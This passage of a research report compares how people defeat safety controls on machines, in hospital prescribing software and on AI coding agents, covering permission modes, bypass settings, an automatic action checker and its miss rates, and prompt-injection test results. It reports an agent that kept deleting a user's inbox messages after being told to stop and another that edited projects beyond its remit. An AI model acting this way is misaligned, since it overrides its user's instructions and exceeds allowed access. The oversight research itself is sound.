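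The matrix is crude. It gives the same rating, "present", whether defeating a safeguard brings one slight gain or ten clear ones, although people would surely do it more often for ten. The rating also doesn't predict what any particular worker will do, which, as DGUV acknowledges, also depends on the company's culture and how frustrated people are. But the matrix does give designers a list of tasks to fix before anybody gets hurt. DGUV recommends that buyers go through it with a machine's future users before ordering the machine.

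### Removing the motive and making it harder

This method became part of ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on guards, according to DGUV's *MaSeM*, which describes a web version of the matrix. In *Stop manipulation*, a guide from the safety equipment maker Pilz, the designer first assesses the motive for defeating the interlock, then tries to remove or reduce it by changing the design or adding an operating mode. If some motive remains, the designer adds measures against reasonably foreseeable kinds of defeat.

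Those measures have to deal with tricks like the one workers can use on an ordinary door switch. The switch sits on the frame, and a metal tongue on the door slides into it when the door closes. If a worker pushes a spare tongue into the switch, the machine runs with the door open. The designer can use a switch that accepts only its own coded tongue, mount it out of reach or fix the tongue permanently to the door. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), by one of the researchers behind the 2006 study, also suggests programming the machine's control system to check whether the switch's signals are plausible. For example, if a worker must open the door to change each workpiece, but the switch signals that the door has stayed shut all morning, the control system can detect that something is wrong.

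Neither approach is enough by itself. DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025), a guide for manufacturers, warns that people may defeat a safeguard even when they have little reason to, if doing so takes hardly any time or material. But a safeguard that resists tampering and also blocks necessary work can make a machine useless. In *Evaluating the incentive to defeat protective devices* (2012), the engineer Tomei describes being called in at least twice to review machines that their protective devices had made unusable. A worker who can't bypass the switch may also find a worse workaround, as the British machinists did when they took off the whole guard.

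The added resistance also depends on careful installation. Switch makers supply single-use screws to keep the tongue on the door, but DGUV reports that machine makers usually do not use them. A worker can then unscrew the tongue and put it in the switch.

The steps follow the same order as the hierarchy of controls, and the aim is to design out the worker's motive for tampering. This approach also gives manufacturers a reason to learn about tampering after a sale. DGUV describes a vicious circle in which workers bypass a bad guard, the company tolerates it because nobody has been hurt, and the manufacturer hears no complaints and builds the next machine the same way. It advises companies that find a bypassed guard to restore it at once, then ask the people involved why they bypassed it, without looking for someone to blame.

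### What applies to software?

The percentages are estimates for German factories, so we cannot use them to predict how many people will switch off a control on an AI agent. Permission data from coding agents are a better guide to that. The reasons people disable safety devices are more likely to apply to AI agents, because they concern people who have work to finish and a control that delays them.

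The matrix question also applies to the invoice agent from earlier sections. Suppose a supplier changes its bank account and the agent has to correct fifty unpaid invoices. If each correction needs its own approval, the clerk would gain a lot by switching approvals off for the afternoon, and might forget to switch them on again. The agent is then like a machine without a set-up mode. The company could provide a batch approval that shows the new account once, lists all fifty invoices and lets the clerk check the change with the supplier. The company should assess this task separately, even if it comes up only twice a year, because approvals switched off for it may stay off for every later payment.

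Defeating a control can take much less effort in software. The German workers needed about 12 minutes to defeat a safety device on one machine, whereas an administrator may be able to change a setting for a whole company in seconds. The change may also be harder to see than a missing door. The 2006 researchers thought their sample might contain too many obvious defeats and too few made in a machine's software.

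Other differences favour the software designer. A machinist can remove a guard with a screwdriver, but a clerk may have no access to the system that stores the approval rule. A guard also stays off until somebody puts it back, which did not happen in most of the German cases, whereas a program can automatically turn approvals back on after an hour or when the batch is finished.

The person harmed may also be different. Many of the machinists defeated the guard even though it protected their own hands. If the clerk switches off approvals and the agent pays a fraudster, the company or its suppliers mainly bear the loss. The clerk may therefore have even less personal reason to leave the control on, unless the company makes the change visible to somebody who would lose money.

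## How well do warnings and training work, compared with a block?

Surveys of factories show that people often bypass guards, but they don't show whether a warning in the same place would have protected people better. Hospital prescribing software allows a more direct test. Doctors in many hospitals order drugs on a computer that checks each order against the patient's record. If an order looks dangerous, the software can show a passive warning, which needs no reply; a soft stop, which the doctor must respond to but can dismiss; or a hard stop, which the doctor cannot pass alone. Researchers can randomly assign doctors to different versions of the software and compare what they order.

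### A block on two drugs

Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania published two trials of this kind in 2010. One concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Strom, quoted by Penn Medicine, the university's hospital group, called this one of the very few drug interactions shown to matter. Pharmacists already phoned clinicians who prescribed the two drugs together, but some clinicians continued to prescribe them.

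*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the block that the team tried. When a clinician ordered warfarin or the antibiotic for a patient already taking the other, a window appeared and the order did not go through. To prescribe warfarin, the clinician first had to stop the antibiotic. A clinician who thought the patient urgently needed the antibiotic had to phone the pharmacy. Clinicians could bypass the block without a call only by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia, which they did for just seven alerts. The team called this a "nearly hard stop". Clinicians in the comparison group got the usual phone call from a pharmacist, so the trial did not test the block against an on-screen warning.

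The trial began in August 2006 with 1,981 clinicians, most of them junior doctors, at two Philadelphia hospitals. The researchers counted a response as "desired" if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians with the block responded this way to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%). In the comparison group, the software would have raised 148 alerts, and clinicians gave the desired response in 20 of those cases (13.5%).

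Clinicians reordered the drug after 43% of alerts with the block and 86% without it, so the block halved the reordering rate. Strom and Schinnar write that it made clinicians 88% less likely to reorder, but that figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.12. The odds of reordering were 128 to 20 without the block and 83 to 111 with it, a fall of about 88%. When an event is this common, its odds can fall by a much larger percentage than its rate.

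The 194 alerts came from only 55 clinicians treating 52 patients, so some were probably repeated attempts at the same order. The researchers adjusted their analysis for this. The block worked best in its first three months and became steadily less effective after that, although the two groups still differed when the trial ended.

### Why the ethics board stopped the trial

The university's ethics board was so sure the block would work that it at first questioned whether withholding it from the comparison group was ethical. It approved the trial on condition that the researchers check for unintended harm every month. After six months, the board stopped the trial early because the block had interfered with the treatment of four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get a preventive course of it. The other two had their warfarin delayed, one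 by a day and one by three days.

The researchers found no infection or clot in the four patients' records that the delays could have caused. But the four were about one in 13 of the patients whose orders set off the block, and the board thought the danger serious enough to end the trial. Strom says in International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* that the clinicians probably got distracted before they called the pharmacy. The same article cites an editorial by David Bates, a Boston physician, who pointed out that this antibiotic is the best drug for some serious infections. Bates thought that waiting was more dangerous for patients with one of those infections than taking both drugs.

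These delays also reveal a weakness in the trial's main measure. If a clinician gave up on an antibiotic that the patient urgently needed, the researchers would have counted this as the desired response. The 57.2% therefore measures compliance, some of which was harmful or could have been. The trial also can't show whether the block did more good than harm, because no one knows how many bleeds it prevented. Strom and Schinnar acknowledge this, and say that finding out would require a further review of the records of patients who received both drugs. Penn Medicine said that about 300 patients a year received both in its hospitals, and noted that the combination is sometimes justified, for instance in patients with HIV.

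### Asking for a reason

The team also tested a gentler control, a warning that clinicians could override. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) studied orders that combined warfarin with a group of painkillers that includes ibuprofen. They randomly assigned 1,963 clinicians to either the passive warning that came with the hospitals' commercial software or a custom alert. The custom alert asked for a "reason for override", according to the trial's registry entry, Veeva's *Warfarin and non steroidal anti inflammatory drugs NSAID customized alert*.

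Asking clinicians for a reason made no measurable difference. They gave the desired response to 25% of the custom alerts, which asked for a reason (114 of 464), and 28% of the passive ones (154 of 560). The adjusted odds ratio for inappropriate ordering was 1.22 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16), so the custom alerts could still have had a modest benefit or done some harm.

| Drugs in the trial | Control | What the clinician had to do to go ahead | Desired response |
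|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin and an antibiotic | Phone call from a pharmacist | Hear the advice and keep the order | 13.5% |
| Warfarin and an antibiotic | Near-block | Phone the pharmacy or enter the one accepted reason | 57.2% |
| Warfarin and a painkiller | Passive warning | Nothing | 28% |
| Warfarin and a painkiller | Warning that asked for a reason | Enter a reason | 25% |

The percentages can be compared only within each pair of drugs, because clinicians may have had better reasons to combine warfarin with the antibiotic than with a painkiller. The difference between the pairs is therefore not evidence that a passive warning works better than a pharmacist's call.

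Still, the two results are compatible. Entering a reason takes a few seconds and leaves the decision with someone who has already made it. Getting past the near-block usually required a conversation with a second person, a process Penn Medicine describes as "deliberately inconvenient". We don't know whether the second opinion or the inconvenience mattered more. Some clinicians may have dropped an order because they expected the pharmacist to object, and others because they didn't want to make a call. The difference matters to a designer because a second opinion should mostly stop bad orders, while inconvenience also discourages good ones.

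If an AI agent needs a clerk's approval to make payments, asking the clerk to type why a payment is necessary would resemble the painkiller alert. It might produce a useful record, but it probably wouldn't stop many payments. Requiring a colleague to also approve any change to a supplier's bank account would be closer to the near-block, with a similar risk of delaying a legitimate payment when the colleague is busy.

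### Blocks in other hospitals

Few studies have compared hard stops with soft stops directly. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* reports on a Yale University review of 32 articles, only four of which made this comparison. Three found that hard stops worked better. The fourth, on reminders to renew orders for restraining patients, found no difference. None compared how often patients came to harm under the two kinds of stop.

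The Yale review also found that people worked around hard stops. In one hospital, clinicians who had to record the purpose of chemotherapy before finishing a note reported avoiding the note template. Researchers elsewhere suspected that users entered false data to stay below the threshold for a block. In a third case, many clinicians took the fastest route through a compulsory pain assessment, even when this left contradictory information in the record. A false entry is in one respect worse than an ignored warning, because the next doctor may rely on it.

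A block is easier to justify when a mistaken refusal does little harm. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* (Horng, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) describes a hospital that made doctors phone the laboratory before repeating any of more than 1,200 tests. Doctors made the call for only 3% of the blocked orders, and the hospital avoided about $184,000 in costs over two years, not counting the doctors' time on the phone. Doctors may have wanted some of the other 97% but not thought them worth a call. But a patient can usually wait more safely for a repeat blood test than for an antibiotic.

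Horng and colleagues changed the ordering software in their own emergency department to put a red highlight around the checkbox of anything staff had already ordered during the same visit, without a pop-up or a block. Unintentional duplicate orders fell by 49% for laboratory tests and 40% for scans and X-rays. Duplicate drug orders, which were already rare, did not change significantly. The study compared the years before and after the change, so it is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but it suggests that a mild signal can work well if people see it before they choose. It probably helped that the duplicates were accidental, since a doctor who has forgotten an earlier order is glad to be reminded, whereas someone who wants to go ahead can ignore the highlight.

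### What override rates leave out

Clinicians override most warnings from prescribing software. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. For warnings about drug interactions, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and found an average override rate of 90%, while O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, found 79.8%. Rates vary so much between studies that neither average is a good estimate for any one hospital.

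A high override rate can mean careless users or bad warnings. Suppose a program shows doctors 1,000 warnings, of which only 50 concern a real danger. A doctor who judged every warning correctly would override 95% of them. A doctor who dismissed them all without reading them would override 100%, which is only slightly more, but would put patients at risk in the 50 dangerous cases.

Researchers have to judge overrides one by one to tell such doctors apart. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists, doctors and nurses compared overrides with published guidelines and patients' charts. The share they judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. It was consistently high for allergy warnings, at 63.4% or more, often because the patient had already taken the drug without trouble. For drug interactions it ranged from 0% to 95%. O'Sullivan and colleagues found a similar spread,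 from 3.2% to over 90% of overrides judged inappropriate.

Reviewers within a study mostly agreed with one another, but each study used its own criteria, so stricter or looser standards may explain part of the variation between studies. The judgements also depend partly on the reasons clinicians gave. One of the most common, "will monitor", can be a sound reason to go ahead with a risky combination if somebody then does the monitoring, but it is also easy to click without following through.

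### Is it fatigue?

People often blame high override rates on alert fatigue, in which excessive or irrelevant warnings lead users to dismiss the important ones too. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding can become a habit when most alerts are false. This explanation is plausible, but researchers have rarely measured alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that explained how to identify it. That review used the number of alerts as a proxy, which assumes without evidence that more alerts cause more fatigue.

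To test whether users have stopped paying attention to alerts, Ray and colleagues propose a better method, which is to establish how often users respond appropriately and then look for a significant and lasting fall. They also suggest comparing different kinds of alert, because users who have stopped paying attention should override all kinds at similar rates. In one study they discuss, the rates differed considerably, and drug-interaction alerts had the most inappropriate overrides but not the most overrides overall. Those clinicians may have been reading the alerts but underestimating the danger, perhaps because the alerts did not make its severity clear.

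The remedy depends on why users ignore warnings. If they are tired of frequent warnings, they need fewer and more accurate ones. If they misjudge one kind of danger, removing warnings could hide real cases, and stating the severity more clearly would help more. A company whose clerks approve nearly everything an AI agent proposes can't tell from the approval rate alone which remedy it needs. It could check a sample of approvals, or see whether clerks refuse dangerous requests more often than harmless ones.

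Clinicians in the antibiotic trial complied less after the first three months, which looks a little like the pattern that Ray and colleagues describe. But the trial didn't record whether they were right to comply, so they may have grown careless, or they may have learned when the combination was justified.

Warnings can also come at a bad time. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched 18 staff at a London hospital respond to 119 alerts (*Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*). Prescribers overrode an alert asking them to assess the patient's risk of blood clots 14 times out of 15 on ward rounds, but only 6 times out of 19 at other times. On ward rounds, junior doctors typed in orders while a senior colleague moved on to the next patient, and they usually left the assessments until the afternoon. The numbers are small,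 but the alert's wording was the same in both settings, so the circumstances probably explain the difference.

This alert also caused some of the same problems as a block. It appeared for every drug, and the order did not go through until the prescriber either completed the assessment or pressed an override button and gave a reason. One prescriber described entering many drugs, forgetting to press the button for a potassium replacement, and realising only when somebody asked why it had not been prescribed. A soft stop can therefore also delay treatment if people can leave it unfinished without noticing.

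### From better prescribing to healthier patients

Warnings change what some clinicians prescribe. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, 58 of which reported better prescribing. The randomised trials, which were more rigorous, found improvement less often (8 of 13) than the other studies (50 of 56). One of those eight trials tested the near-block on warfarin and the antibiotic. Most of the 69 studies did not meet the reviewers' quality criteria.

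It is less clear that alerts benefit patients. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies, seven of them randomised trials, with 43,413 patients in total. Alerts modestly influenced prescribing but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent. The odds ratio was 0.86, with a confidence interval from 0.56 to 1.34, which is consistent with either a useful benefit or a small increase in harm. One possible explanation is that many of the drug combinations that trigger alerts seldom hurt anyone, so avoiding them makes little difference.

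### What training can do

Training is meant to influence the same people as a warning, but it comes earlier and can include much more explanation than a pop-up. Its effects on knowledge, behaviour and injuries need separate evidence, because an improvement in one doesn't guarantee an improvement in the next.

Knowledge is probably the easiest to improve, as the car-seat studies suggest. But knowing about a danger may not change what people do. The British machinists, for example, bypassed interlocks they considered necessary.

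Training is more likely to change behaviour when people break a rule because they don't understand it. Many hospital wards keep drugs in computerised cabinets, which nurses can override to take out a drug before a pharmacist has checked the prescription. This is useful in an emergency, but nurses also do it when nothing is urgent. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, links frequent overrides to inconsistent procedures and confusion about when staff may use them, and suggests that poor training may be partly to blame. Better training can reduce that confusion, but the review also reports that nurses use overrides to avoid queues, which training does not shorten.

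The evidence on injuries gives less support to training as a main defence. The review of 100 workplace studies discussed earlier favoured engineering controls, and it found that measures aimed at individuals, such as sending each worker on a course, were less effective than those aimed at whole groups. But it also favoured combining measures, so a company that installs a block still has reason to train the people who use it.

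Training is essential for situations the designer could not have foreseen, because a block covers only the cases that somebody specified. A block also depends on the information in the system. The London prescribers pointed out that an allergy alert is useless if nobody has recorded the allergy. A doctor trained to ask the patient may still discover it.

People who work with a block also need to recognise when it is wrong. The designers of the near-block foresaw one legitimate reason for prescribing the antibiotic and built it into the window. In any other urgent case, the patient depended on a clinician who understood that waiting was dangerous and knew to phone the pharmacy. Even a well-trained clinician can be called away before phoning, so the software should also keep the unfinished order visible or alert the pharmacist to it.

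The clerk who supervises an invoice agent needs similar knowledge. Suppose the owner of a long-standing supplier dies, and a relative writes to ask for payments to go to a different account. The sums are normal, the supplier is approved, and the agent treats the letter as a routine update. If the company has not blocked account changes, only the clerk's judgement can stop the payment. The company can teach the clerk to pause the agent and phone the supplier on a number already on file. Even with a block, the clerk has to decide whether the request is genuine, and know whom to ask so that a real supplier gets paid.

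## What do people do with AI agent controls they can switch off?

Many people approve nearly every permission request from an AI agent, and some turn the requests off entirely. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which may request permission dozens of times a day and let developers reduce or skip the requests. Anthropic has published usage figures and an experiment on its coding agent, Claude Code, and independent researchers have surveyed developers who use agents from several makers.

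### How a coding agent asks permission

A coding agent works by running commands on a computer. To fix a bug, it might read some files, edit one, run the tests and delete whatever the tests left behind. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a manual mode in which Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, and waits for the developer to allow or refuse them.

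Developers can reduce the number of requests in several ways. They can answer one with "don't ask again", or write a rule that allows certain commands in advance. Such a rule can be as narrow as a single test command or as broad as every Python program, which lets the agent do almost anything. They can also write rules that forbid commands, and these apply in every mode. In plan mode, the agent first writes a plan and normally edits nothing until the developer approves it.

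The "--dangerously-skip-permissions" option skips the requests by starting bypass mode, which Anthropic recommends only for isolated environments where the agent cannot damage the rest of the computer. The first time, a warning asks the developer to accept responsibility for what the agent does unchecked. The program saves the answer, so later sessions skip the warning. Even in bypass mode, Claude Code still asks before a few actions, such as a command it recognises as deleting the user's home directory. Recent versions let developers turn off these requests too, with a setting whose name includes "EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY".

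According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, having the agent ask the developer about everything was a deliberately cautious default, but it meant that nobody could start a large task and walk away. In auto mode, a second AI model checks the agent's riskier actions in the developer's place, allowing those it judges safe and blocking the others. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another approach or asks the developer. Anthropic made auto mode the default on three of its subscription plans in August 2026 and later extended it to the rest.

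### Approving, pre-approving and skipping

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the program's permission requests. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

A high approval rate is as hard to interpret as a high override rate in a hospital, because most commands are routine and deserve approval. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they plausibly push back when they have something worth judging. But users also reject plans to ask for changes, so the rejection rate for plans and the approval rate for commands measure different kinds of decision.

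There is clearer evidence that many users switch the requests off. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and 62% of users had either used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule to pre-approve shell commands, often one broad enough to cover any Python program.

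Some of this is sensible. A developer may have pre-approved only a harmless command, and some of the bypassed sessions probably ran in isolated environments, as Anthropic recommends. The 62% therefore can't be read as the share of users who removed all protection.

Experienced users also give the agent more freedom. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* summarises an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Anthropic attributes the rise to growing trust. Another possible reason is that more cautious people stop using the agent before their 750th session, while people who dislike supervising it closely keep using it with approval requests off. Experienced users did not make up for the extra freedom by stepping in much more often, according to The Decoder's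 *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

### A planted dangerous command

To find out whether people notice bad requests, researchers have to know which requests are bad, so Anthropic planted some in a coding study. It hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company running the sessions recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode's checker.

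The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the checker stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full comparison:

| | Checker blocked the command | Checker allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the automatic checker and the tester would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the checker alone. In this experiment, a person clicking through requests added almost nothing to the automatic check.

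Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the checker's rate stayed the same. This looks like approval fatigue, the counterpart of alert fatigue in hospitals. But fatigue can explain only part of the testers' failure, because they missed about 83% of the commands even early on. Asking for approval less often might have kept their rate at 17%, which would still be poor protection. The drop may also be partly because the testers who reached 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest.

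The experiment has weaknesses. Anthropic was testing its own product as it prepared to make auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a folder were deleted, and they could reasonably have assumed that a test environment was safe. Developers protecting their own work may well stop more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. But the testers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated. These biases would have to be very large to explain a gap of 75 percentage points, but 13.6% is not a good estimate of how often real developers stop dangerous commands.

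The catch rate also doesn't measure false alarms, so a checker that blocked every command would have scored 100%. In a separate test on 10,000 actions from its own employees' work, Anthropic found that an earlier version of the checker blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts whose owners had agreed to let it use their data. An AI model graded how much harm the agent had done in each session, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A harm score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a company's live database.

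Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm that was at least that severe and that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found that the rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level it tested.

This is weaker evidence than the experiment because nobody assigned the modes at random. Developers may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, such as changes to live systems, and that alone could make manual approval look more dangerous.

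The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and the two modes may not have been flagged at the same rate. Suppose, for illustration, that each mode ran 10,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 100 with manual approval and 300 in auto mode. At Anthropic's rates, about six sessions with manual approval and seven in auto mode would have been seriously harmful. The gap could therefore disappear if auto mode produced more flags. It could also be wider than it looks, because an agent that doesn't stop to ask can do more work in a session and so has more chances to do harm.

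### What the checker misses

Anthropic's earlier article reports worse results. The company collected 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and the checker missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent to it. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

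Anthropic concludes that auto mode is a big improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully. It advises against replacing careful human review of high-stakes systems with the checker. The tester experiment suggests that few people review so carefully for long, but some do, and some of the 52 cases came from employees who had refused the action themselves.

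A checker can also miss harm that isn't visible in the command. In many software projects, "make clean" deletes temporary files, but a faulty or malicious project file can make the same command delete the source code. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing safeguards on 102 tasks in which a tool with a harmless-sounding name would destroy a file. Every safeguard let the damage happen in at least 35% of the tasks. One of the six was Claude Code's auto mode, but the test used a different AI model as the checker, so the result may not match the product people use. The paper's own system, which ran each command in a sandbox first, checked the effects and undid them if necessary, reduced the damage to 7.8% of tasks.

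OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has an automatic review mode. In July 2026, Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test Codex and Claude Code against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Attacks on Codex succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with automatic review, which OpenAI has since updated. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, but the newest Claude models also resisted nearly all of them in bypass mode, so these results are weak evidence about Claude Code's checker. The Codex figures are better evidence that automatic review helps.

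### What developers report

Surveys by independent researchers have found similar results. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, most of whom used Claude Code, and many also used GitHub Copilot or Codex. It asked about seven kinds of action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands, and 64% said they often approved at least one kind without looking closely.

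Developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully were only slightly more careful about approving its actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Reviewing the code will not reveal that the agent read a password file or deleted something along the way.

Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about an incident probably doesn't make developers careless, since those who approve more may run into more problems. But the result doesn't support the idea that hearing about incidents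 makes people review requests closely. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review than others did, for six of the seven kinds of action.

People give mixed accounts of how they handle permission requests. In a second survey, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, found that 47.7% of respondents said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Of the respondents, 22.4% refused to give blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time. Most (76.6%) said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which is a reasonable use of limited attention if they do it.

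The 18 developers whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed gave reasons much like those of workers who bypass machine guards. One said that having to click every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". Another described reading nothing when they had three hours to deliver something. A third worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests became familiar.

Both surveys relied on volunteers reporting about themselves, so their percentages may not hold for developers in general. People also tend to overstate how careful they are.

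### When people write their own rules

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

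One group approved or refused every action and blocked about 60% of the seven unrequested ones. Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. This group blocked only about 40%. In a third group, a model approved some actions but referred all seven unrequested ones to the participants, who blocked 54%.

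Setting rules in advance gave weaker protection because people seldom chose firm ones. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. An "ask" rule therefore depends heavily on a later decision, which someone may make in a hurry. The 16 "never" rules blocked all 31 actions they covered. This doesn't prove that firm rules are better, since people presumably chose "never" for things they felt strongly about.

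Participants blocked far more in this study than Anthropic's testers did. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the unrequested actions were often harmless. 88% of the people who had to approve each action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. There were also only 18 requests, and each described the action in plain language, including the amount or recipient. Both probably helped. Yan added some participants to the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended, so there is reason for some caution about the difference between the groups as well.

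### Damage after people relaxed the checks

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. ("YOLO mode" is a common nickname for letting an agent act without asking for approval.) Weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions, usually to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the user had approved a request that didn't make the consequences clear, such as one to run a setup script that contained harmful code.

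These reports show that damage happens after people switch off the checks. They can't show how much switching them off raises the risk, because nobody knows how many sessions ran without the checks and caused no damage, and people don't report those sessions. Approval requests would not have prevented all 80 cases, because people often approve dangerous commands when asked.

Smaller problems arise when people give an agent more access than the task needs. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed but the developer had not intended.

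Telling an agent to ask first is even weaker protection. Yan describes a safety researcher who instructed an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and continued when told to stop. The researcher had relied on an instruction in place of a control, rather than relaxing one.

### Fewer requests and firmer limits

If people have limited attention, asking them about everything may protect them less than asking about a few important things. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who has already approved some 300 routine actions, and is likely to approve a malicious one without scrutiny, with a reviewer who gets five requests and can read each of them. Auto mode applies the same idea by interrupting people less, which also reduces their motive to switch everything off. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode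 because constant requests were pushing its engineers towards bypass mode. About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May 2026 have included a blocked action.

The requests that remain should be easier to judge. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most agents in commercial use show a raw command on a single line, which technical users may understand but others usually can't. Some products ask users to approve a whole plan instead. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether an action can be undone. For example, the invoice agent could show one request, "pay £14,000 to an account added yesterday; the bank cannot reverse this", instead of twenty requests to call the payment system.

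Anthropic has also added limits that do not depend on anyone's attention. The checker is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's code or passwords to an outside service, even if the user asks. Companies can add their own prohibited actions. When a developer enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends any broad pre-approvals that would let commands skip the checker, and restores them when the developer leaves. If the checker blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the developer for approval.

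These limits are firm only while auto mode is on. A developer can leave auto mode by pressing Shift+Tab, run the forbidden command by hand or, unless an administrator has prevented it, start a session in bypass mode. Anthropic also lets administrators disable auto mode, choose which mode sessions start in and forbid particular commands outright.

None of this research compares a locked control with an optional one. In Anthropic's experiment, an automatic check was far better than a person's approval at stopping planted commands. To learn whether locking helps, a company could disable bypass mode for randomly chosen teams and only advise the others against using it. It would then have to count the damage in both groups, the legitimate work the lock prevented, and the times people switched tools to get around it.

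The existing results suggest that locking the automatic check on is more worthwhile than forcing developers to keep answering approval requests. Manual approval caught only about one dangerous command in seven in the experiment, and the frequent requests would annoy developers. Keeping the automatic check on would preserve much more protection with fewer interruptions. Blocking bypass mode isn't enough to do this, because a developer can still switch from auto mode to manual approval and approve a dangerous command alone, unless the company has forbidden that command in every mode.

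## What happened when cars began to monitor their drivers?

If people supervise an automated system badly when unmonitored, designers can try monitoring them too. Carmakers have done this for about ten years. A partially automated car steers within its lane and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. The car also checks whether the driver is paying attention. These checks are an oversight control, and the driver is an operator who may want to defeat them, for example to read messages on the way to work.

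### How a car judges attention

The older method uses a torque sensor, which measures turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detects none for a while, the car reminds the driver to hold the wheel. A driver reading a phone can avoid the reminder by nudging the wheel occasionally or hanging a weight on it. The car may also remind a driver who is watching the road with both hands resting lightly on the wheel.

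The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, found an extreme case in a fatal 2016 Tesla crash in Williston, Florida. Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation, was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected force from the driver's hands on the steering wheel for a total of 25 seconds. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* calls monitoring drivers by steering-wheel force inadequate.

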